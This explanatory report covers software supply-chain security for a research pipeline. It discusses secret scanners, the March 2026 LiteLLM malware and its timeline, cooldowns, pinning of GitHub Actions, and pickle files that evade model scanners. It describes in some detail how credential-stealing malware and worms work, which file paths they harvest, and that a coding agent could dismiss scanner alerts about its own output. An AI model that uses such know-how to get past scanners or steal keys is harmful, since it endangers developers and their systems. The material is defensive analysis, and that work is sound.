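Scanners do much worse on finished web applications. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from JavaScript that one organisation's applications sent to visitors' browsers. The best scanner that only reads files found 37%, the best one designed for running applications found 78%, and 14% went undetected by all nine. Gorijala has a stake in one of the tools, and one organisation's applications may not be typical. Still, the credentials had passed every scan the organisation ran before release, in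 many cases because its build system inserted them after the source code was scanned.

### Where to scan

The later a scan runs, the more copies of a key may already exist. The table compares the main places.

| Place | What a scan there can catch | What it catches too late or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before commit, on the developer's machine | A key before it enters Git | Commits from machines without the scanner, or where the developer skips it |
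| At push | A key before it reaches GitHub | Secrets without a supported format, and pushes where the developer overrides the block |
| Full history | Keys that someone has deleted from the current files | Always late, because others may have copied the repository |
| Notebook outputs | Keys that the code printed | Keys inside images, such as screenshots |
| Container images | Keys that the build process added | Late if others have already downloaded the image |
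| Scraped corpora | Strangers' keys, before the group publishes them | Keys that the text converter has split across lines |
| Agent settings files | Keys for the agent's tools | Files outside the folders that the scanner searches |

GitHub's push protection scans new commits as the developer uploads them and blocks the upload if it finds a supported secret. GitHub turned it on by default for public repositories in early 2024, according to GitGuardian's *GitHub Push Protection*. An organisation's private repositories get secret scanning only if the organisation enables a separate GitHub product, so the nightly job may not be covered.

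GitHub's *Secret scanning detection scope* lists limits on what its scanning can detect. Push protection covers only the patterns that cause the fewest false alarms, and may miss older versions of a token. It skips pushes larger than 50 MB to public repositories, a size that a few data files can reach. If a large push makes the scan time out, GitHub accepts the push and raises any alert afterwards. Secret scanning finds two-part credentials, such as an AWS identifier and its secret, only when both parts are in the same file.

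The developer can also turn off push protection. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, did so and published administrator keys for three AWS GovCloud servers and passwords for dozens of internal systems. The repository, named "Private-CISA", dated from November 2025. A GitGuardian researcher found it and, after the owner failed to respond, contacted the journalist Brian Krebs in May 2026.

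A key committed to Git stays in the history even after it is deleted from the current files. Scanning the history shows the group which keys to revoke, but it can't undo the exposure. The scan should also cover generated files. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) ran Gitleaks on open-source Android projects and got hits in 19% of them. Those hits will include false alarms. Keys for cloud services turned up disproportionately in generated files, such as `.snapshot` and `.dill` files. The `.dill` files matter to researchers because Python programs use them to save objects from memory, and a saved object can contain the key it used to connect to a service.

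Notebooks carry a similar risk because a Jupyter notebook stores code and output in one file. If a student prints the environment settings and then deletes the line that printed them, a key may remain in the saved output. Notebook files also put a backslash before each quotation mark, which can place an unexpected character right after a key and cause the kind of miss that Mishra found. Direct evidence is limited, as Wang and colleagues' test included only three notebook cases. Gitleaks judged all three correctly, TruffleHog two and Whispers one. Clearing all outputs before each commit is safer than relying on a scanner to find keys in them.

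A container image, the package of files from which a container starts, is built in layers, so a key added in one layer remains in the image even if a later layer deletes it. GitGuardian searched the internet for image registries and GitLab servers that their owners had left open, and found secrets in 18% of the images and 12% of the repositories. About 15% of the secrets in images still worked. Owners who leave a server open are probably careless about keys too, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.

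Scraped web pages occasionally contain other people's keys. Gorijala cites a crawl of 10 million pages in which Demir and colleagues found 1,748 distinct credentials, about one for every 5,700 pages. Of these, 84% were in JavaScript files, which a simple fetching script does not download. A corpus of source code is riskier. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025. A group that publishes such a corpus also republishes any keys in it.

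Agent settings files are a newer place to look for secrets. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. Users list the tool servers in a settings file, often with the key for each one. GitGuardian found that popular setup guides recommend putting keys there. It counted 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked.

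Agents may also load "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts for a task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a skill can contain a credential in an ordinary English sentence, or print one, which then enters the model's input. Scanners built to find quoted strings in code do not cover either case.

One key can easily be in several of these places. GitGuardian analyzed data that a credential-stealing npm worm had taken from 6,943 machines, 59% of them build servers, and found that each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. Removing only the copy that a scanner finds may therefore achieve little.

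### What GitGuardian's totals can show

GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1.28 million were for AI services, an increase of 81%. In a separate check, the company found that most of the working secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked four years later.

These figures come from a company that benefits when leaks look alarming. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) describes an earlier GitGuardian total as a vendor's measurement and "not a census", because it depends on what the detectors cover, what counts as a secret and how the company handles duplicates. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024. The 34% increase implies a revised figure of about 21.4 million, which fits the company's statement that it reprocessed older data with a better filter for false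 alarms. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, so better detection may explain part of the 81% increase.

Public commits grew by 43% in the same year, faster than the number of secrets. By these figures, the rate of leaks fell slightly, from about 15.7 to 14.8 per 1,000 commits. More secrets reached GitHub because people uploaded much more code.

GitGuardian also reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, against a baseline of 1.5% for all public commits. The baseline equals 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits, so it appears to count secrets per 100 commits, and a commit with ten keys would count ten times. The monthly figures peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%, which is below the 3.2% reported for the year. A yearly average can't exceed its highest month if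 both measure the same thing.

Even an exact twofold difference would not show that Claude Code causes leaks. From April, its commits were on average about twice as long as human ones, so the leak rate per line may have been about the same. People may also use Claude Code more for new projects that connect to many services and so have more keys to leak. By December, its leak rate had fallen to 13 per 1,000 commits, level with the human rate, and the difference in length had also disappeared. This fits the explanation based on length, but it also fits GitGuardian's suggestion that a better model, released in late September, made fewer mistakes. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure", since a developer decides what to accept and upload.

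An independent study suggests the opposite for coding agents as a group. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) by five coding agents with those by humans in repositories that also received agents' work. Patterns for hardcoded credentials matched 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones.

Claude Code's rate was higher, at 3.3%, but that is about eight of 241 requests, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 6.5%, a range that includes the human rate. Claude Code's requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines against 52 for people. Kraishan did not confirm that the matches were real secrets, and the data end in July 2025, before the peak in GitGuardian's figures. In both studies, developers chose which tasks to give to an agent, so neither study can separate the agent's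 effect from the task's.

The nightly job's agent also writes code and reports that end up in the repository. Before uploading anything, the commit job can scan them on its own machine, where the agent can't change the scanner's settings or dismiss alerts about its own output.

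## Reviewing packages before they are installed

A commit that passes a secret scan can still add a package whose code reads every secret on the machine. Even without a new commit, the nightly job runs code that nobody has reviewed if its installer fetches the newest LiteLLM. LiteLLM is a good test case for the available controls because users who upgraded too quickly in March 2026 installed malware, while those who upgraded too slowly in April kept a serious flaw.

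### What dependency review does

Dependency review shows which packages and versions a proposed change would add before anyone accepts it. On GitHub it works as follows:

1. GitHub compares the dependencies in the pull request with those in the latest commit of the target branch, as GitHub's *dependency review* explains, and lists what the change would add, remove or update.
2. It looks up each new version in an advisory database, a public catalogue of known flaws and known malware. Each entry names a package and the affected versions.
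3. It applies the group's rules. GitHub's *configure dependency review action* lists the options, which include forbidden licences, advisories to ignore, and whether to check packages that only developers use. The group also chooses how severe a flaw must be to fail the check.
4. If a version breaks a rule, the check fails. The group can make GitHub block the change until the check passes, or treat the result as a warning.

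The reviewer also sees when each version came out and how many projects use the package, according to GitHub's *About dependency review*.

Because the review covers only what changes, it doesn't warn about a vulnerable version that the group already runs. Dependabot, a GitHub service, checks existing dependencies against the same database and opens pull requests to update them. The review can also miss transitive dependencies. If the repository's files list only DSPy, and the installer adds LiteLLM during the build because DSPy needs it, GitHub may not detect LiteLLM unless the build reports it.

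Malware published an hour ago is usually not in the database yet. An attacker uploaded the first poisoned LiteLLM release at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. The Python advisory about it appeared at 16:15, more than five and a half hours later (reproduced in full in Schaumann, 2026, *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*). By then PyPI had already removed the release. A review that relied on this advisory would have approved the malware for as long as anyone could download it.

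If the nightly job's requirements file lists `litellm` without a version number, a new release changes nothing in the repository, so there is no pull request to review. Datadog, a monitoring company, offers a free tool called Supply-Chain Firewall that does the lookup when someone runs `pip install` or `npm install`. This covers installations without a pull request, but it too blocks only packages that someone has already reported.

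### Lock files and hashes

A lock file records the exact version of every package in the dependency tree and a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one byte changes the hash. When the job installs from the lock file, the installer calculates the hash of each download and stops if it doesn't match the recorded one.

Lock files can be long, since they include every transitive dependency. Willison, in *22 posts tagged "supply-chain"*, tried the `pip lock` command in version 26.1 of pip, Python's standard installer, on two packages and got a 519-line file. PyPI's *Incident Report* also recommends `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes`. It warns that the popular `pip freeze` doesn't produce a lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

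Pinning a package to a version number does not determine which file is installed, because one release can contain several, for instance for different operating systems. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen PyPI token could add a new file to a release that was years old, and a job pinned to that version might have installed it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, knew of no attack that had used this method. If a lock file includes hashes, the installer rejects the added file regardless of the release's age.

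A matching hash proves that the file is the one the group locked, but not that the file is safe. Hash checking also protects only installations that use the lock file. If the agent in the nightly job runs `pip install litellm` in its shell, pip ignores the lock file when choosing a version.

Lock files matter because package authors rarely set strict version limits. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) accepted the poisoned versions. Most specified only a minimum version. This is reasonable for a library, since two libraries that require different exact versions of LiteLLM can't run together, but it leaves the application's owner to pin the versions.

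### Code that runs without an import

Installing a package can run its code before any program imports it. A Python package distributed as source code can run its own build script during installation, and npm packages can define scripts that npm runs when it installs them. The group can tell pip to accept only prebuilt packages, called wheels, which have no build script. It can also tell npm to ignore install scripts, although a few packages then stop working.

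Neither setting would have stopped the second poisoned LiteLLM release, version 1.82.8, which was a wheel containing a file named `litellm_init.pth`. Python uses `.pth` files to find installed packages, but it also executes any line in them that begins with `import` every time the interpreter starts. Once 1.82.8 was installed, every Python program in that environment ran the malware, whether or not it used LiteLLM. The first poisoned release, 1.82.7, hid the malware in the code for LiteLLM's gateway, so it ran only if a program imported that code.

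FutureSearch writes that the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran during `pip install`, while Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) describes it as running when Python next started. The difference hardly matters in a pipeline, where the next command usually starts Python within seconds, but it matters to someone inspecting a suspicious package. Installing the package to inspect it is dangerous, whereas downloading and unpacking the file without starting Python in that environment is fairly safe.

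### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

An attacker compromised LiteLLM through an unpinned dependency. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that its build system downloaded the security scanner Trivy without fixing a version, a few days after attackers had compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived publishing tokens as environment variables, so the compromised scanner could read the PyPI token. The attacker used the token to upload two releases directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

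Callum McMahon, an engineer at the research company FutureSearch, installed the second release six minutes after it appeared. McMahon's own project was safe because it was limited to older versions of LiteLLM. But the code editor Cursor had started a small tool server on the same laptop, and that server depended on LiteLLM with no upper version limit. The table combines times from FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack*, PyPI, LiteLLM and the advisory.

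| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:39 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.7 |
| 10:52 | The attacker uploads version 1.82.8 |
| 10:58 | McMahon's editor downloads 1.82.8 |
| 11:09 | McMahon forces the frozen laptop to restart |
| 11:40 | McMahon finds the malicious file |
| 11:58 | McMahon confirms that the file is still on PyPI and reports it |
| 13:11 | PyPI quarantines LiteLLM, so nobody can install it |
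| By 16:00 | PyPI and LiteLLM have deleted both releases |
| 16:15 | The advisory appears |

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and shell histories. It encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address chosen to look like LiteLLM's. It also tried to retrieve whatever the machine could read from Amazon's secret manager. It then installed a background program that regularly checked the attacker's server for more code to run, so uninstalling the package would not have been enough to clean an infected machine. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines, the malware also tried to spread to the other machines.

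LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malware did not affect the official Docker image, which many groups use to run the gateway, because the image pins its dependencies to specific versions. Groups that built their own image that day with an unpinned `pip install litellm` may have installed the malware.

### How many installations were affected

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two releases in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between the first upload and the quarantine. It estimated that 40 to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were unpinned, meaning that they took the newest version. The estimate is easy to check. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, and a week has 10,080 minutes:

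- 15 million / 10,080 ≈ 1,490 installations a minute
- 20 million / 10,080 ≈ 1,980 installations a minute

Over 152 minutes, that makes between 226,000 and 302,000 installations. Dividing 119,000 by these totals gives 53% and 39%, close to PyPI's range. This assumes traffic that Tuesday matched the weekly average. If installations are more frequent on weekdays than at weekends, the true share was somewhat lower.

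FutureSearch's widely repeated figure of 46,996 downloads covers only the 46 minutes from 10:39 to 11:25, which FutureSearch took to be the whole period of exposure. LiteLLM likewise says that the releases were available for "about 40 minutes". But McMahon, who works for FutureSearch, downloaded a fresh copy of the malware from PyPI at 11:58. This is consistent with PyPI's timeline, in which PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, also at 11:58.

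The two counts are compatible because they cover different lengths of time. FutureSearch's figure works out at about 1,020 downloads a minute. If PyPI counted downloads in the same way, about 72,000 more followed in the remaining 106 minutes, or 680 a minute. PyPI's figure is the better measure of the attack because it covers the whole period.

Neither figure is the number of victims. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as an environment in which the malware ran, but some of those downloads were probably by security scanners and mirrors that never ran the package. Conversely, a group might download the package once and copy it to fifty machines. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports 434,000 affected software pipelines, more than three times PyPI's download count.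 Shared copies could account for the difference, but the entry's summary doesn't explain how the pipelines were counted, so the figure is hard to rely on.

### What a cooldown would have done

A cooldown is a rule that blocks package versions published less than a set time ago. With a three-day cooldown, an installer would have ignored both poisoned releases until the morning of 27 March. It would have picked 1.82.6, the newest release old enough to qualify, without anyone having to notice a problem. PyPI had deleted the poisoned releases by the afternoon of 24 March, so even a one-day cooldown would have been enough.

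A lock file made before 10:39 that day would also have kept the malware out, because the installer would have kept fetching the older files it listed. But if a student had regenerated the lock file at noon, it would have recorded the malicious file with a correct hash. The next installation would then have installed the malware from PyPI or the machine's cache, or failed if neither still had a copy. The group should therefore apply the cooldown whenever it updates the lock file and install only from the lock file the rest of the time.

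Without either control, the nightly job's exposure to the poisoned releases would have depended on its time zone. A job that started at 2 a.m. in Auckland or Honolulu would have run while they were on PyPI. One that started at 2 a.m. in London or New York would have missed them, because they were not yet available that night and were gone by the next.

Most JavaScript package managers added cooldowns between September 2025 and February 2026, according to a survey by Andrew Nesbitt that Willison summarises. For Python, uv accepts the setting `exclude-newer = "P3D"`, where P3D means three days, and pip has had an equivalent since April 2026. PyPI recommends putting the setting in the user's global configuration so that it applies to every installation. A global setting would have protected McMahon, whose infection came from a tool that the editor installed in the background.

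Dependabot's cooldown is narrower because it delays only Dependabot's own pull requests. Since July 2026, Dependabot has by default waited until a release is three days old before proposing the update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). If the nightly job installs the newest version by itself, the cooldown has no effect on it.

The evidence for cooldowns is that people have usually caught poisoned releases of popular packages quickly. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* lists Solana web3.js, Axios and ua-parser-js, all caught within a few hours. But such lists include only attacks that somebody discovered, and malware that goes undetected for a month would pass a three-day cooldown. A package with few users may also go unexamined for much longer than LiteLLM did. William Woodruff, who named the practice in November 2025, claims only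 that cooldowns stop most of the highly visible attacks aimed at large numbers of users.

### If everyone waited

If people notice a poisoned release only after someone installs it, a three-day cooldown that everyone follows might just delay the malware's discovery by three days.

The March compromise supports this objection to cooldowns. McMahon found the malware because it crashed the laptop. The `.pth` file started a new Python process to steal the credentials. That process read the same file on starting and launched another, and this repeated until there were about 11,000 processes. The attacker presumably did not intend this. Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* concludes that "we got lucky", arguing that without the bug the malware would still be collecting secrets unnoticed.

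The malware was also hard to find. McMahon asked Claude Code to investigate, and in its first analyses it attributed the processes to ordinary developer tools and concluded that the suspicious command was not malware. McMahon kept asking until the agent found the file. A global cooldown on that laptop would have prevented all of this, but someone else would then have had to find the malware.

But people other than users also check packages. Three days later, the same attackers poisoned telnyx, a package for telephone services. This time PyPI's trusted reporters, whose reports carry extra weight, triggered an automatic quarantine. PyPI also works with security researchers who scan packages regularly. They can do this before anyone is infected, so a cooldown gives them time to work without reducing what they can see. The telnyx releases were online for 3 hours and 42 minutes, longer than LiteLLM's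 but far less than three days.

One case is weak evidence, and the researchers had an advantage because the March attack on LiteLLM had just shown them what to look for. The telnyx malware encrypted its stolen data with the same public key as the LiteLLM malware. Still, some signs of the LiteLLM attack were visible without installing the package. Neither poisoned version had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page, and version 1.82.8 contained a startup file that was not in the source code. When attackers poisoned Axios a week later, Willison noticed that the malicious version also had no matching GitHub release.

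Some people will always install new releases immediately, either because they never set a cooldown or because they need a new feature. If nearly everyone used cooldowns, they would probably delay the discovery of some malicious releases. That possible delay is a reason for registries to pay for more scanning, but it hardly justifies a research group with unpublished data installing new releases early.

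### The database flaw of April 2026

A month after the malware, LiteLLM users faced the opposite problem, because delaying an upgrade left them exposed to a flaw that the new release fixed. The primary advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026), describes an SQL injection flaw in how the gateway checked keys. LiteLLM inserted the key from an incoming request directly into the text of a database query. An attacker with no account could therefore send a specially written "key" and read the gateway's database, where it keeps the credentials it manages. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, and version 1.83.7 fixed it with a parameterised query.

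In March, LiteLLM had told users to pin a known safe version "such as v1.82.6 or earlier". Version 1.82.6 contained no malware, but it had the database flaw, as did 1.83.0, the clean release that followed the attack. Dholakia and Jaff had also reported in March that their investigation had found no way to attack the gateway without authentication. A group that pinned its gateway to 1.82.6 and didn't update it was well protected against new malware, but anyone who could reach the gateway could exploit the flaw.

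Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after its disclosure. The 36 hours run from 16:17 UTC on 24 April, when the advisory entered GitHub's global database. LiteLLM had already published the advisory on its repository page on the evening of 20 April, so attackers watching that page could have had more than five days' notice before that first attempt. Clark saw attempts to read the tables of keys but no sign that the attacker had used any stolen credentials. On 8 May, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The CISA entry, which CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) reproduces, set a deadline of 11 May for fixing the flaw.

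The dates weaken this case as an argument against cooldowns, though people cite it as one. Dholakia and Jaffer write in *Security Update* that they released the fix before publishing the advisory. A three-day cooldown on version 1.83.7 would therefore have ended by the evening of 23 April, more than two days before the first attempt that Sysdig saw. A two-week cooldown would have been much riskier. Other flaws may leave less time, since attackers can compare a new release with the old one and work out what it fixes.

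The usual solution is to exempt security updates. Dependabot opens pull requests for security updates immediately, regardless of the cooldown, and Renovate, a similar tool, does the same by default. The exemption works only if the tool can identify an update as a security fix, which depends on the global advisory database. Between 20 and 24 April, LiteLLM's advisory was public but not yet in that database, so Dependabot would have treated version 1.83.7 as an ordinary release.

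A cooldown in pip or uv also delays security fixes unless someone overrides it. PyPI shows how to override it in pip by setting the waiting time to zero for a single command. That command should name the exact version the advisory recommends, because asking for the newest version could install a malicious release published after the fix.

Sometimes the group can reduce the risk from a flaw while it waits to upgrade. The April advisory gives a setting, `disable_error_logs: true`, that blocks the known route to the flaw. Keeping the gateway off the public internet also helps, since an attacker has to reach it first. The nightly job was not at risk, because it uses LiteLLM only as a library and has no gateway database. If the advisory blocked one of its pull requests, the group could reasonably add that one advisory to its list of exceptions and record why.

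### Worms that publish packages

The attackers who poisoned LiteLLM had already automated the step from one package to the next. In March 2026 they released CanisterWorm on npm. Datadog Security Labs describe how it spread:

1. The worm steals npm tokens from an infected machine.
2. It finds out which packages each token can publish.
3. It copies each package's description, so that the page looks unchanged, and raises the last part of the version number, for example from 1.4.1 to 1.4.2.
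4. It publishes the new version with itself inside, and waits for someone to install it.

By default, npm records a version range that includes later small updates. Because the infected version's number is only slightly higher, projects without a lock file install it automatically. The worm reached 28 packages from one publisher, 16 from another, and a few more.

The best-known worms of this kind are called Shai-Hulud. The first appeared on npm in September 2025 and searched its victims' machines with TruffleHog, a scanner that many groups use to protect themselves. The TanStack attack of May 2026 belongs to a later wave called Mini Shai-Hulud, and the worm in Red Hat's packages followed in June.

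Such malware looks in the places where developers keep their keys. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, lists dozens of files and folders that the LiteLLM malware searched. The table shows the ones most likely to exist on a researcher's machine.

| Location in the home folder | What it usually contains |
|---|---|
| `.npmrc` | Token for publishing npm packages |
| `.git-credentials`, `.netrc` | Passwords and tokens for GitHub and other servers |
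| `.ssh/` | Private keys for logging in to servers |
| `.aws/`, `.azure/`, `.config/` | Cloud credentials and settings for many programs |
| `.kube/`, `.docker/` | Logins for clusters and image registries |
| `.pgpass`, `.my.cnf` | Database passwords |
| `.vault-token` | Login for a secret manager |
| `.bash_history`, `.zsh_history`, `.psql_history` | Past commands, including any that contained a password |

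The LiteLLM malware arrived in a Python package but also stole npm tokens, which attackers can use to publish poisoned JavaScript packages. Even a group that publishes no packages could lose a lot if the files in the other rows were stolen. Most of these files are absent if the nightly job runs its packages in a container without anyone's home folder. In the split version of the job, malware in the agent's container could reach little more than the one-night pass for the model and the data the launcher had copied in.

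### What a provenance attestation proves

When a project publishes through Trusted Publishing, the registry can attach a provenance attestation, which names the repository and workflow that produced the file. PyPI has supported attestations since late 2024. Each one includes the file's hash and is recorded in a public log with the Git commit, so anyone can check that this exact file came from that workflow.

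The attestation is only useful if the group knows which repository to expect in it. The PyPI page for LiteLLM 1.83.7 lists a workflow in `BerriAI/project-releaser` as the publisher, but the source code is in `BerriAI/litellm`. A rule that accepted only the source repository would therefore reject this genuine release, and one that accepted any valid attestation would also accept a release from an attacker's repository.

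Attestations would have helped little in March. The attacker uploaded the files with a stolen token, so the files would have had no attestation from LiteLLM's build process. But LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing only after the attack, so its genuine releases had no attestations either, and a missing one would not have looked odd. LiteLLM now publishes attestations, so the group should investigate any release without one before installing it.

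Google's OSS Rebuild project checks whether a published package matches its source code. It rebuilds the package from source and compares the two versions, ignoring harmless differences such as compression. This could have exposed the extra `.pth` file in LiteLLM 1.82.8, but only if someone had rebuilt that release before users installed it. When Willison looked in July 2025, the project had covered about 5,000 PyPI packages, a small part of the registry.

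Neither method detects malicious code that is already in the source. An attestation also gives no warning when attackers publish from the project's own repository, which is how the infected Red Hat packages passed every trust control. *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers compromised LiteLLM's release pipeline in October 2026 and used it to publish a credential-stealing version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM withdrew the release the same day, so a three-day cooldown would have kept it out.

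## Checking workflow actions, model files, tool servers and suggested package names

A lock file pins what pip installs, but the nightly job can also run outside code that never passes through pip. Its workflow file calls steps from other people's repositories, and its converter may load a downloaded model that recognises tables in PDFs. The agent may use tool servers and skills that strangers wrote. It may also install a package that doesn't belong to the project, because the agent's model made up a plausible name.

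### Workflow actions

An action is a ready-made workflow step that someone publishes in a GitHub repository. The nightly workflow might use one action to copy the group's code onto the machine and another to install Python. It calls each with a line such as `uses: some-lab/setup-tool@v2`. GitHub looks up the part after the @ sign on every run.

Here `v2` is a tag, a label that points to a commit. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can point it at a different commit. Many maintainers do this so that `v2` always gives users the latest release of version 2. Nobody can redirect a commit hash, because Git calculates it from the commit's files, message, author and parent commits, so a changed commit gets a new hash. When a tag moves, the group gets no pull request to review, just as when an unpinned package has a new release.

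On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved the tags of `tj-actions/changed-files`, an action that lists the files a change affects. Every tag from v1 to v45.0.7 then pointed to one malicious commit, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*. The new code printed the job's secrets in the workflow log, which anyone can read if the repository is public. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-30066* reports more than 23,000 affected repositories. That figure probably includes every repository that used the action, whether or not it leaked anything.

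The security company StepSecurity discovered the attack when its monitoring tool detected a build machine contacting an unexpected address, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. CISA's *Supply chain compromise third party GitHub Action CVE-2025-30066* (2025) identifies another compromised action, `reviewdog/action-setup`, as a possible origin.

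A year later, attackers used Trivy, a security scanner, to steal credentials. Trivy searches code and container images for known flaws, and many projects run it in a job that holds their keys. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that attackers exploited a misconfigured workflow in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that the replacement took several days, so the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials. In an early analysis, *20 Days Later* (2026), BoostSecurity Labs considers it highly likely that the attacker reused the token stolen in February.

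On 19 March the attacker moved all but one of the version tags of `trivy-action` and all seven tags of a companion action, and published a malicious release of Trivy itself. The moved tags pointed to a 204-line script that stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's hosted machines, the script used administrator rights to read secrets from the memory of the program that runs the job, so giving a secret only to the step that needed it offered little protection. LiteLLM's build ran the compromised scanner, which led to the poisoned releases five days later.

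The attacker also copied the author, date and message of each original commit, so the history looked normal at first glance. But commits dated 2021 had a parent from March 2026, which is impossible in a genuine history.

A workflow that had already pinned the actions to full commit hashes would have kept running the old, clean code. GitHub (2025) added a policy setting that fails any workflow with an unpinned action, so a group doesn't have to rely on everyone remembering to pin. But a pinned action receives no fixes until someone changes the hash. Dependabot can propose the change, and a cooldown makes sense here too.

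Pinning covers only the action's own code. An action can call other actions by tag, and GitHub (2026) acknowledges that these nested dependencies remain opaque. In March 2026 it announced a `dependencies:` section for workflow files that would lock them, with a public preview planned within three to six months. *Community tools bring lockfile support to GitHub Actions* (2025) describes `ghasum`, a free tool that already records and verifies checksums for the whole dependency tree. Pinning also doesn't cover programs that an action downloads while it runs. A pinned action that fetched the newest Trivy on the evening of 19 March would have installed the malicious release.

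A pinned hash can also point to an attacker's code, because GitHub lets a workflow reach a commit in a fork (a copy of a repository in someone else's account) through the original repository's name. A commenter on *What’s coming to our GitHub Actions 2026 security roadmap* asked GitHub to end this, since an attacker can put malicious code in a fork of `actions/checkout` and pin to it under the trusted name. The Trivy attacker did much the same, according to the timeline in ramimac.me's *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). Whoever approves a new hash should check that it appears on a branch or release of the real repository.

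Maintainers can help by publishing immutable releases, whose tags can't be moved on GitHub. Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* reports that the maintainers of `setup-uv`, an action that installs the package manager uv, cited tj-actions when they stopped publishing short tags such as `v8`. Users now have to write a full version, such as `v8.1.0`. However, GitHub displayed "Immutable" badges beside the poisoned Trivy tags. Aqua suspects that the attacker moved the tags before publishing immutable releases. If so, the badge proves only that the tag hasn't moved since the release, and a hash that the group has reviewed is better evidence.

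### Model and dataset files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the most common library for building models, saves them in this format by default, and researchers also share datasets as pickles. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. An attacker can write a file that calls a function for running shell commands, and loading that file runs the attacker's command before anyone uses the model.

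Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing data without instructions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory, and the file gives it no function to call. Opening the file therefore doesn't run code from it, though someone may still have trained the model to misbehave.

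Some models need custom Python files from their repository, even if their weights are in safetensors format. Hugging Face's `transformers` library runs these files if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and PyTorch Hub has a similar option called `trust_repo`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) explains that this code runs with the user's full privileges. A group that needs the option should read the files first and set `revision` to the commit it read, because the default branch can change just as an action's tag can. Hugging Face's `datasets` library also ran loading scripts from dataset repositories until version 4.0 dropped them in 2025, and a pipeline with an older version can still run them.

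When the group can't avoid loading a pickle, PyTorch's default loader now allows only functions on a fixed list. Some harmless models need other functions, and their publishers tell users to turn off the restriction with `weights_only=False`, which brings back the original danger.

Scanners are meant to detect dangerous model files before anyone loads them. *PickleBall* (2025) showed that lists of forbidden functions are easy to get around, because Python has many other functions that can do harm. Its test files evaded ModelScan, which uses such a list, and some also evaded ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors what it does.

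*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested five tools on 3,000 popular harmless models and 3,000 malicious ones built for the study to evade scanners.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
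| PyTorch's restricted loader | List of permitted functions | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches system calls | 2,681 | 0 |

The attackers in this test knew about the scanning tools, so the results show how well the tools work against a determined attacker, not how many ordinary malicious files they catch. Still, PickleScan caught only 7 of 57 files from an earlier set of attacks, and ModelScan caught none. Fickling's perfect score is useless in practice because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models.

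The restricted loader caught every file in two of the three attacks. Its total understates its performance because all its misses came from the third attack, which works only if the victim has also installed a malicious package. That package could have done its damage without the model, so package review is the place to stop it. Pradhan and colleagues found lists of packages to install in 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories, and the group should review those packages like any others.

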